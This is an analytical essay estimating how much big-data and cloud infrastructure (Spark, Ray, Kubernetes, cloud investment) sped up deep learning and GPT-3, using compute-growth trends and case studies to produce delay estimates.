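OpenAI might have been able to produce GPT-3, the first important result after the 2019 deal, without Microsoft's $1 billion. Training it took about 310 billion trillion operations. If each GPU did 30 trillion useful operations a second, training would have taken 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $9 million at $3 an hour. Failed runs and smaller experiments probably cost several times as much again, but a well-funded laboratory could still have afforded the total. Finding thousands of GPUs with fast connections between them was harder. Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer, which it ranked in 2020 among the five largest publicly known. Google was the obvious substitute, since OpenAI had already used its cloud for GPT-2 and Dota 2. Negotiating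 with Google, or raising money elsewhere, would probably have delayed GPT-3 by three months to a year.

Later models were harder to pay for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. Without a cloud industry, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to persuade other investors to buy entire supercomputers before either laboratory had much revenue. Their largest models would plausibly have come one to two years later. The best model from any company would have come less than a year later, at a guess, because Google had its own datacentres and enough search income to pay for more.

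These delays are longer but less certain than those estimated for Spark or Kubernetes. The mechanism is the one in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's study, where railways drew in resources that would have gone elsewhere. However, Byrnes was talking about technical tools, and an investment by Microsoft is a very indirect result of those.

### How much datacentre experience carried over

Cloud companies already knew how to find land, get permits, secure electricity, keep machines cool and replace the ones that broke, and much of that knowledge applies to any datacentre. In one quarter of 2024, Microsoft spent $19 billion on buildings and equipment, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. About half went on datacentres that it expected to earn money from for 15 years or more, and most of the rest went on servers. Microsoft's experience was probably most useful for the datacentre half.

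FTC staff found that AI datacentres often need specialised networks, because chips that train one model constantly exchange results. They also need a great deal of power and cooling. Amazon had started to adapt its machines for such work before deep learning took off. In 2010 it linked 880 of its cluster machines into a system fast enough to rank 146th on the list of the world's top supercomputers, Argonne National Laboratory reported. Amazon offered these machines to supercomputing customers with faster connections than its ordinary machines had, so here too the cloud borrowed from high-performance computing.

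AI developers passed some expertise to cloud companies. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI would need, and Anthropic helps Amazon design its AI chips. Suppliers of AI computing did not need a long history in the cloud. CoreWeave began by mining cryptocurrency and later became a large supplier, with OpenAI among its customers. But it could buy equipment and hire engineers from an industry that had already grown large because of the cloud.

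### Who got the computing

Anyone with a credit card could rent Amazon's GPUs in 2010, the kind of access the Berkeley group praised in 2017. When demand for chat models rose sharply in 2023, some AI developers had to wait months for servers. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, an employee of one cloud company complained that "a few large customers" with steep discounts were hoarding scarce GPUs. The partnerships that gave OpenAI and Anthropic their computing power may have made it harder for others to get enough.

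Researchers had noticed an imbalance well before that. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences to see who published more after AlexNet's victory in 2012. They used the non-AI conferences to estimate how the AI conferences would have developed without deep learning's unexpected success, then compared that estimate with what happened.

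| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The increase for large technology companies is almost twice the 23 papers a year they published at an average computer science conference. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap partly to a "compute divide", because an analysis of the papers' wording showed that these companies worked more on deep learning than universities did.

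Computing power is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AlexNet needed only two gaming cards, which a low-ranked university could have bought. Companies also had data that nobody else could use, and they paid salaries that universities could not match. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count showing that companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The wording of papers is not enough to distinguish a shortage of GPUs from a shortage of people who know how to use them.

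The results suggest that renting did not put everyone on an equal footing. Universities could rent GPUs throughout the years when the gap opened, but hourly rental helps most with short bursts of work. A group that trains networks all year needs a large budget whether it rents or buys. Without the cloud, poorer universities would have lost an occasional large experiment, but they would probably have published about as many deep learning papers.

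## Which tools carry over to a new kind of AI

OpenAI prepared GPT-3's text with Spark, but nobody trains a network of that size on Spark. Several groups tried to train smaller networks on it from 2015 onwards. One of them, at Berkeley, where Spark began, gave up and wrote a new system called Ray. This is relevant to the forecast that led Byrnes to mention big data. He expects computing power, tools and experts that exist because of today's AI to speed up whatever replaces it.

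### Why Spark was slow at training

Spark divides a job into rounds. In each round, every machine applies the same operation to its own share of the data, and the next round starts only when all the machines have finished. This works well for filtering web pages, because the shares are large, take about equally long to process and don't depend on one another.

Synchronous training of a neural network also proceeds in rounds, but each round would require moving too much data in Spark. Every Spark operation makes a new copy of the data instead of changing it in place, which lets Spark recompute lost pieces after a crash. Because a network's parameters change at every training step, the machines would have to collect and redistribute hundreds of megabytes tens of thousands of times.

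Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2015), in *SparkNet*, measured this on five machines rented from Amazon. Sending out AlexNet's parameters and collecting the results took about 20 seconds, while one GPU needed only about 2 seconds to compute a training step. If *K* machines divide each step among themselves, then

speed-up = *C* / (*C*/*K* + *S*)

where *C* is the time one machine needs for a step and *S* is the time for the exchange. With five machines this is 2 / (0.4 + 20), or about 0.1, so five GPUs would have trained the network ten times more slowly than one.

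The Berkeley group therefore changed the training method to suit Spark. Each machine trained its own copy of the network for 50 steps before Spark averaged the copies and sent the result back. A round now took 50 × 2 + 20 = 120 seconds, five-sixths of it spent computing. In that time five machines completed 250 steps, while a single GPU would have completed 60. Training would have been 4.2 times faster if all the steps had been equally useful, but in practice it was 3.8 times faster.

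| GPUs (one per machine) | Hours to reach 45% accuracy | Speed-up | Speed-up per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without Spark | 55.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 2.4 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 0.43 |

Going from five machines to ten saved less than two hours, probably because averaging more separate copies of the model wastes more of their work. A similar gain was easier to get without Spark, since four GPUs in one machine trained GoogLeNet about 3.5 times as fast as one GPU. Linking three of these four-GPU machines through SparkNet made training 2.7 times as fast as on one of them, and linking six made it 3.2 times as fast.

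Engineers at Yahoo took a different approach with CaffeOnSpark, which ran the deep-learning program Caffe on the company's Hadoop machines. They kept the exchange at every step and made it fast enough by connecting the GPUs with InfiniBand, the supercomputer network that the Stanford group had used in 2013. Spark still managed the data and the machines, but the exchange bypassed it. *DeepSpark* (2016), which introduced a rival system, claims that SparkNet and CaffeOnSpark "seldom achieve speed-up" on clusters of ordinary hardware. SparkNet's own results contradict this for at least one rented cluster, though they also show that the gains soon ran out.

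Intel's *BigDL* (2018) went furthest in using Spark itself, running training as a series of standard Spark jobs. According to *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020), a survey of such systems, BigDL computed faster than TensorFlow on ordinary processors but lost time to communication. Each job lasted a couple of seconds, and on large clusters Spark could be too slow at scheduling them. The survey concludes that BigDL works best on a single machine, although it was designed to use many.

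These systems were still useful, and Moritz and colleagues had never aimed to beat specialised systems. A company with its customer records in Spark could train a modest network on those records without moving them to other software. But this convenience helped businesses apply deep learning more than it helped researchers advance it.

### Millisecond tasks and the move to Ray

Spark suited reinforcement learning even less. A program often practices in a simulated game or robot body. Some simulations last much longer than others, so waiting for the slowest one in each round wastes time. Suppose one processor runs a 1-second game and then a 9-second one, while another runs a 9-second game and then a 1-second one. If both must finish a round before either continues, the two rounds take 18 seconds. Without the wait, both processors finish after 10 seconds.

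In *Real-Time Machine Learning* (2017), Nishihara, Moritz and colleagues tried a simple version of this work, training a program to play an Atari game. The Spark version was nine times slower than an ordinary version that did one thing at a time. Their own prototype was seven times faster than the ordinary version, or 63 times faster than Spark. The comparison gave Spark an advantage, because the group could not easily divide the GPU work in Spark and counted it as if Spark had divided it perfectly.

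Spark's result on this task came from the pieces of work being too small, not from waiting for slow games, since the task did proceed in rounds. Each piece lasted about 7 milliseconds, and Spark typically needs tens of milliseconds to schedule one. If scheduling takes 30 milliseconds, a machine that handles one piece at a time spends about four-fifths of its time waiting for instructions. The same delay would add only about 0.05% to a one-minute filtering job.

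The prototype became Ray. In *Ray*, Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues (2017) write that the project started as a Spark library for training and simulation. They abandoned Spark because it ran tasks in rigid rounds, added overhead to each task and lacked *actors*. An actor is a process that keeps its state between requests, such as a half-finished game or a network already loaded on a GPU. Ray combines actors with ordinary tasks, which compute a result and keep nothing. It also lets each machine schedule most of its own work, which keeps a central scheduler from becoming a bottleneck. On 100 machines, Ray started 1.8 million empty tasks a second.

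The group then compared Ray with software that others had written for particular methods. In one test, a simulated humanoid robot trained with Ray learned to walk in 3.7 minutes on 8,192 processor cores, while the best published time was 10 minutes. The special-purpose program had several hundred lines of code for communication between machines and failed at 2,048 cores. The group changed seven lines of a serial version of the same method to run it on many machines with Ray. In another test, Ray cut the cost of training by a factor of 4.5, mainly because it could run simulations on cheap machines without GPUs. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the tests concern the kind of work Spark could not do.

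OpenAI became Ray's best-known user. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a Ray conference in 2022 that the company was using Ray to train its largest models. Microsoft AI uses it too. Ray also coordinates OpenRLHF and verl, two open-source programs for reinforcement learning on language models. Their workload is close to what the Berkeley group had in mind in 2017, although the group's examples were games and robots.

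Even so, Ray had substitutes. OpenAI wrote Rapid for its Dota 2 program, and the Berkeley group behind Ray complained that researchers kept building one-off systems like it. A few hundred lines of communication code might take a good engineer several weeks, so Ray probably saved a large laboratory weeks or a few months on each new kind of project. It probably saved more time for a university group without such engineers.

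### The code, the ideas and the people

Hardly any of Spark's code can have carried over to Ray, which the group wrote as a new system of about 40,000 lines, mostly in C++. Some of Spark's ideas did carry over. Like Spark, Ray stores results that never change and records how it computed each one (the *lineage*), so that it can repeat the work if a machine fails. It stores data in Arrow, a big-data format, and keeps its own records in Redis, a key-value store. The design also draws on MapReduce and on Omega, one of Google's cluster managers.

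But Ray's developers had sources other than Spark for most of the ideas they needed. CIEL, an earlier research system, already tracked lineage and could create new tasks while a program ran. Actors date from the 1970s, and so do *futures*, the placeholders that Ray returns for results it has not computed yet.

The people carried over more completely than any of the tools. All four who wrote the SparkNet paper (Philipp Moritz, Robert Nishihara, Ion Stoica and Michael Jordan) also worked on Ray, and Stoica had helped to create Spark. They published SparkNet in November 2015 and the prototype of Ray, its replacement, in March 2017. They learned from Spark exactly which delays to remove, but they also spent part of those 16 months fitting neural networks to a tool that didn't suit them. On balance, Spark may have saved them a few months or no time at all.

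In 2017, Stoica and colleagues praised big-data systems for their part in AI's success, but in the same paper they named systems built for other purposes as one reason why reinforcement learning had seen so little practical use. They wrote that "none of the existing systems satisfies these requirements", referring to the simulations that reinforcement learning needed. The existing software didn't fit reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning was not a new kind of AI and used the same neural networks and chips.

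### Byrnes's forecast and the replies

Byrnes made his remark about big data while arguing over how long a successor to language models would take to develop. Bouchard had written in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that a new approach would almost certainly need more than seven years to get from first conception to AGI. Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI, but he thought Bouchard was far too confident. He pointed out that language models were an obscure topic with a few papers in 2018, and seven years later they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach would take seven years or less.

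He added that the comparison probably understated the speed, because a successor would start with far more computing power, better tools such as PyTorch and JAX, and "armies of experts on parallelization". Bouchard replied that both tools existed in 2018, since PyTorch had its first public release in January 2017 and JAX appeared in December 2018. Byrnes said he meant how much they had improved since then. For example, a feature added to PyTorch in 2023 makes programs run up to twice as fast.

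titotal's objection that the tools fit today's methods was more serious, because a successor is likely to meet bottlenecks that nobody has worked on. Byrnes accepted that only some tools would be useful. Those would still help, he replied, and he pointed out that people already use JAX for many calculations outside deep learning. JAX takes numerical programs written in Python, compiles them for GPUs and other chips, and can work out gradients automatically. Physicists have used it to simulate fluids and molecules, for instance, which have no layers of neurons but do involve large arrays of numbers.

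Bouchard then distinguished general-purpose tools from specialized ones, a distinction that fits the history well. Docker and rented virtual machines can run any software, so they should help with applications that nobody can anticipate. It is much less clear that PyTorch would help with ideas outside deep learning. Spark was in between, because it could process any large dataset but assumed that tasks would be large and similar. That assumption failed as soon as researchers wanted to use it for training.

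How much carries over therefore depends on how different the successor is. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. A successor might branch off from today's models at chain-of-thought reasoning (2024), at the transformer (the 2017 network design behind language models), or as far back as the first neural networks of the 1950s. The table gives a rough judgement of what would still be useful in three cases.

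| What changes | Containers, storage, rented machines | GPUs | PyTorch and JAX | Software tuned for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the network learns, but not its design | Useful | Useful | Useful | Mostly useful |
| The network's design, still trained with gradients | Useful | Useful if most of the work is matrix multiplication | Useful | Partly useful |
| No gradients, and many small, irregular calculations | Useful | Possibly slower than ordinary processors | JAX perhaps, for the arithmetic | Little use |

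A successor might also be part language model. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Byrnes, argues that a new approach could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence very quickly. A commenter objected that people could combine the new approach with language models, which would make progress more gradual. If so, more of the current software would remain useful.

### The hardware lottery

Existing tools can also slow down a new idea by making its rivals look better. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

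Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the field turned to other methods until gaming chips (GPUs) made the training fast enough. Hooker also discusses capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two of TensorFlow's developers, found in 2019 that the main calculation in capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but was hard to run efficiently on GPUs with the software then available.

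SparkNet shows how a tool can change research. Moritz and colleagues chose to average the copies of the network every 50 steps because Spark couldn't exchange results more often. If Spark had been the only way to use many machines, researchers would have concentrated on methods in which machines rarely communicate, and those methods might have seemed like the natural way to train a network. Google's slow move from ordinary processors to GPUs is a similar case.

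However, it is hard to show that a good idea ever lost out for this reason. Capsule networks may have faded because they were no more accurate on large problems, and nobody knows how they would have done on chips designed for them. A bad fit also gives people a reason to build something new. The Berkeley group replaced Spark with a working prototype in under a year and a half, and Google designed its own chips for neural networks once it had enough use for them. The delay is likely to be short when the mismatch is only in software. A new chip takes years and a lot of money, and investors will rarely pay for one before the idea has produced results. Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chip makers specialised further in methods that were already successful.

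The AI researcher Richard Sutton has said that funding for fundamental research is hard to find, and Bouchard thinks it is especially scarce for unusual ideas. If so, huge clusters will not help a new approach much at first, because its inventors won't have access to them.

### What the past can and cannot support

Byrnes argued that a successor to language models could develop *faster* than they did after 2018. Docker, Kubernetes, Spark and rented GPUs can't explain why it would, because they were all already in use by 2018. The extra speed would have to come from what has changed since then, mainly more computing power, better deep-learning software and more experts. The tools of the big-data years support his forecast only as an example of one generation's software helping the next.

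The history of deep learning justifies expecting that general-purpose tools will still work with a new kind of AI and that skilled people will move quickly to a promising method, but not that specialised tools will fit. The success of GPUs also doesn't mean that the next important method will suit them as well as neural networks did. Neural networks may have become the important method partly because they suited GPUs, so the history may leave out methods that suited GPUs badly.

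Byrnes's case is strongest on computing power. Bouchard dated the invention of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, to 1970 and AlexNet to 2011, 41 years later. Dean says researchers spent much of that time waiting for faster chips. Researchers developing a successor that runs well on GPUs would not have to wait. Byrnes also believes that the human brain needs much less computing than today's language models. If a successor needed as little as the brain, a small group could develop it on a few machines, as AlexNet's builders did, and would have little use for software that manages thousands of them.

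The time better tools would save again depends on the bottleneck. Suppose a successor would take seven years with the tools of 2018, with 30% of that time spent on engineering. Tools that made the engineering twice as fast would save about one year, and perfect tools would save about two. If engineering took 60% of the time and the new tools made it five times faster, the seven years would shrink to 3.6. Language models that write code could move the result towards this larger saving, since they make it faster to build whatever software a new method lacks.

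Neither share is known. The same commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that developing that core took many years of research and development. If researchers spent most of those years building and scaling systems, a successor could arrive much sooner. If they spent most of them working out the ideas in the guide, better tools would help only by making each attempt quicker.

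## How large the combined effect could be

Each case estimates the delay to a single result, such as a few months for AlexNet or a few weeks for GPT-3's data filtering. Estimating the effect on deep learning as a whole requires a common unit, and training compute is the easiest to measure. It began to grow much faster around 2010, as big-data and cloud tools were spreading. As with railways and Chicago, the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other, but the growth rate provides a way to convert extra compute into time saved.

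### How fast training compute grew

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952, and fitted trends to the estimates.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010–2022, most systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months |
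| Late 2015–2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months |

The fast trend barely changes if it starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet, instead of 2010. The last row covers unusually large systems, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which used about a hundred times as much computing as other systems of the time. But Sevilla and colleagues chose the group partly by judgement and had few examples, so its slower growth may be noise.

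Few papers report their training compute, so someone has to reconstruct it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, includes two such calculations for AlexNet. Passing one image through the network takes 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, and computing the gradient triples the work. For 90 passes through 1.2 million images, this comes to

0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 90 × 1.2 million ≈ 490 million billion operations.

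The other calculation starts from the hardware. Two cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, ran for five and a half days. If they did useful work a third of the time, they performed about 500 million billion operations.

The two results agree well, but the AlexNet paper describes its training unusually clearly. When other papers leave out the hardware, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the source of the 123 estimates, often infers the chip from the year of publication and assumes that it did useful work 10% of the time. Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the choice of systems. OpenAI used only about 15 and found a doubling time of 3.4 months.

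All these figures cover only the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Kubernetes and rented machines mainly served experiments, so much of their contribution may not show up in measurements of training compute.

Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, according to the research group Epoch AI. For the largest models since 2018, it found that the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. The share of each chip's capacity that developers used grew only about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data. Software that kept chips busier therefore explains little of the growth. Software that let researchers use more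 chips at once could explain more, but researchers took much of that software for training itself from supercomputing.

Compute for ordinary systems did not grow faster after Docker and Kubernetes appeared in 2013 and 2014. It doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards. If the tools had made a great difference, growth might have sped up, but this test is too crude to detect a modest effect. Growing 5% faster would shorten a doubling time of 5.7 months to 5.4, and the uncertainty in the trend is several months wide.

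### Turning extra computing into months

If a tool lets researchers train with more compute than they otherwise could, the time it saves is

months gained = doubling time × log₂(factor gained)

The logarithm counts doublings. A tool that doubles the available compute gains one doubling time, and one that quadruples it gains two.

| Training compute multiplied by | If compute doubles every 5.7 months | If compute doubles every 21.3 months |
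|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 1.25 | 1.8 months | 6.9 months |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 19 months | 71 months |

The same 25% gain saves about two months at the fast pace and almost seven at the slow one. Which column applies depends on how fast compute would have grown without the tool, because that determines how long researchers would have needed to make up the difference.

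The fast pace of compute growth is the better choice for estimating the effect of big-data and cloud tools. Using the older, slower pace means assuming that deep learning's rapid growth would not have happened without these tools, but researchers were already using gaming chips, and they and their employers were increasingly willing to pay for more of them. By Epoch AI's figures, training compute grew about 660,000-fold from AlexNet to GPT-3, or 19 doublings in less than eight years. At the slower pace, that would have taken 34 years.

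Google's cat experiment ran on a thousand machines for three days, while AlexNet trained on two gaming cards for less than a week. Epoch AI estimates that the cat experiment took 600 million billion operations and AlexNet took 470 million billion. The difference is only 28%, which the formula converts to a lead of two months. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the two runs were about the same size.

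The conversion has changed a little since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If training compute grew only that fast, a 25% gain would now equal three months of growth.

### Algorithms that need scale

People usually want to know when a model of a given ability would have arrived, and ability depends on algorithms as well as compute. If algorithms improve independently of compute, they help a laboratory that is short of compute catch up.

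Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large versions of Meta's Llama models that shared a training recipe to estimate how much ability improves with extra compute, then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, but the plausible range ran from no progress to fiftyfold.

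With threefold progress a year on top of the growth in compute, the combined total doubles every 3.2 months. A 25% gain in compute then equals one month of growth instead of two.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that the two kinds of progress are independent. They trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Most changes saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together made training less than ten times more efficient. At several model sizes, they then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

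Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gave the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The balance in the second row is between network size and the amount of training text. Developers had been putting most of their extra compute into larger networks until 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that they should increase the text in equal proportion. Both this change and the move to transformers save more compute as training runs get larger. Because the gains multiply, each change's share is calculated from logarithms, and these two account for 88% of the total.

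If this is right, whatever made large training runs possible also produced most of what people count as better algorithms. However, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size. When they varied the main difference in trends by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

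Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the finding with two formulas. The usual assumption is that ability depends on *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Their extreme alternative is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. When compute is the limit, ability depends on *T*² and stops improving once compute stops growing. A laboratory that misses out on a 25% gain in compute then gets no help from new algorithms and falls behind by 1.8 months instead of one. In this extreme case, the dependence on scale would therefore roughly double the delay.

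The same economists offer another explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. They might instead have found methods that got more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

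Nobody knows how good those other algorithms would have been, but important ideas did not always need large clusters. OpenAI lists several influential results that used little computing. The experiments behind Adam, a popular training method from 2014, used less than an eighth of AlexNet's compute, and the original transformer used about 15 times as much as AlexNet. A group with a few dozen GPUs could have run either. Researchers needed far more computing to discover how well transformers worked at scale than to invent them.

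### Why the delays do not add up

The upper estimates from the cases add up to a delay of almost three years for GPT-3: a year for ImageNet's labels, a year for Microsoft's money, and about eleven months for DistBelief, Common Crawl, Spark and Kubernetes together. This total is meaningless for several reasons.

Some of the delays would have overlapped. If replacing Common Crawl had taken four months and finding another investor had taken six, GPT-3 would have been six months late, not ten. Some tools were also needed together, so adding their effects counts the same months more than once.

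Other tools could replace each other, so the delay from losing any one of them looks short when the rest are still available, and adding up those delays underestimates the combined effect. OpenAI could have replaced Common Crawl by running the Nutch crawler on rented machines, but Nutch needs Hadoop. It could also have replaced Spark with Hadoop, and Microsoft's cloud with Google's. If none of these tools had existed, OpenAI would have had to buy the machines and write a crawler that could recover when some of them failed.

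Gundlach and colleagues measured a similar problem with training methods. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes they tested predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Nobody has run such an experiment on infrastructure, where multiplying the gains could overstate or understate the combined effect.

### Cheap chips waiting for software

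An early delay may also shrink over time. Chips keep getting cheaper while researchers wait for software, so they can move straight to larger models when it arrives. In a 2024 update of its figures, Epoch AI suggests that the field was in a "compute overhang" from 2010 to 2018, when experiments were small compared with the computing available. Developers could expand them quickly until they needed large, dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the slower growth of the largest models after about 2018.

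Language models quickly caught up in size with the biggest AI systems of other kinds. From 2017 their training compute grew about 9.5-fold a year, roughly twice as fast as for AI models in general. Growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, when they had caught up. If compute grows fivefold a year, a field that is six months behind has less than half the compute of other fields. If its compute then grows 9.5-fold a year while theirs continues to grow fivefold, it catches up in about 15 months.

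The eight years between AlexNet and GPT-3 left plenty of time to make up for an early delay. If ImageNet's labels had come a year late, the chips of 2020 would still have been on sale in 2020. But skills and money would not have kept accumulating in the same way during the delay. Google bought its AI companies and hired its researchers after seeing results, and those researchers then learned from each other. A year's delay in 2012 would probably have left some delay in 2020, though much less than a year.

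### A head start or a faster pace

Without a tool that makes every later project faster, researchers fall further behind each year, whereas they could catch up if the tool had given only a single head start.

| Time since the tool appeared | Delay without a one-off gain of 3 months | Delay if all progress is 5% slower without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1.3 months |
| 5 years | 3 months | 3.2 months |
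| 10 years | 3 months | 6.3 months |

ImageNet's labels gave deep learning a head start, since people could use them for years. Kubernetes is closer to a lasting improvement because researchers use it to launch jobs every day, but its advantage would have lasted only until somebody wrote a good substitute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how large a lasting difference can become. They study the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves progress.

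If spending follows OpenAI's own forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model implies that agents would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for completing them 80% of the time, because more of the progress would have to happen during the slow period. The model probably overstates these delays, because it leaves out better algorithms that researchers or AI systems find without more computing.

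Cloud companies' money may have had a lasting effect of this kind. Suppose training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. If it had grown fourfold a year without their investments, the models of 2026 would have arrived about six months later, or almost two and a half years later if it had grown only threefold. Small differences in the assumed growth rate therefore change the result by more than any of the delays estimated for software.

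### A low, middle and high estimate

To estimate the combined effect, suppose nobody had developed MapReduce, Hadoop, Spark, Docker, Kubernetes or Mechanical Turk, or rented out computers over the internet. Web search, gaming chips and supercomputing software would still have existed, and people could have written simpler programs for their own projects. The table gives three sets of estimates of how much later a model like GPT-3 would have appeared. These are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

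| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning becomes popular later | 0 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Share of that delay left in 2020, after catching up | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Extra time for research between AlexNet and GPT-3 | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| Extra wait for GPT-3's text | 0 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| Extra wait for money and computers | 0 months | 6 months | 14 months |
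| **Delay from missing tools only** | **0.5 months** | **5 months** | **20 months** |
| **Delay including cloud companies' money** | **0.5 months** | **9 months** | **26 months** |

AlexNet and GPT-3 were 92 months apart, so the calculation is

delay = late start × share left + 92 × extra research time + the longer of the two waits

In the middle case, the total including the wait for money is 4 × 0.25 + 92 × 0.02 + 6 = 8.8 months. Only the longer of the waits for text and money counts, because OpenAI could have collected text while it looked for investors. The tools-only total leaves out the wait for money.

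Having students label the images would probably have delayed AlexNet by twelve months at most. The 7% is the estimated advantage of Kubernetes over Slurm for a researcher who would otherwise spend 30% of the time launching jobs. Applying the 7% to all research for almost eight years is generous, because OpenAI reports that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and these needed no cluster software.

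The eight months for text are four to replace Common Crawl and four to write the crawling software without Hadoop, if several engineers shared the work. The 14 months for money come from Epoch AI's list of models. After GPT-3 in May 2020, the next model with at least as much training compute was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which AI21 Labs announced in August 2021. AI21 already knew that GPT-3 worked, so the wait might have been longer without OpenAI's example.

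The high estimate is unlikely because it requires every assumption to be unfavourable at once. The next table shows which assumption matters most by changing one at a time, starting from the middle estimate of nine months.

| Assumption changed | Delay with its low value | Delay with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | 8 months | 11 months |
| Share left after catching up | 8 months | 10 months |
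| Extra research time | 7 months | 13 months |
| Wait for text | 9 months | 11 months |
| Wait for money and computers | 5 months | 17 months |

The assumption about money changes the estimate most, by twelve months, and is the least connected to the tools in Byrnes's claim. Microsoft might have paid for OpenAI's computers even without a cloud business if it had wanted to stay close to Google in AI. Excluding money, the wait for text matters most and moves the tools-only estimate between 3 and 11 months. That wait would have delayed OpenAI but hardly affected Google, which had its own copy of the web and could have trained a similar model.

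The compute formula gives a rough check on the middle estimate for tools alone, a five-month delay. At the fast pace, that delay would have made the largest training run in May 2020 about 45% smaller. That is a large reduction to attribute to the lack of data and cluster software, given that GPT-3's builders had several ways to launch jobs and trained on less than half of their filtered web text. The true delay may well be shorter than five months.

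Byrnes named only the years from 2010 to 2015. The estimate for those years is smaller because only Spark, Docker and Kubernetes would have been missing. Replacing Spark might have added up to a month to GPT-3's data preparation. Working without Docker and Kubernetes might have made OpenAI's research take 2% longer over four years, which adds another month. GPT-3 would then have been delayed by about two months.
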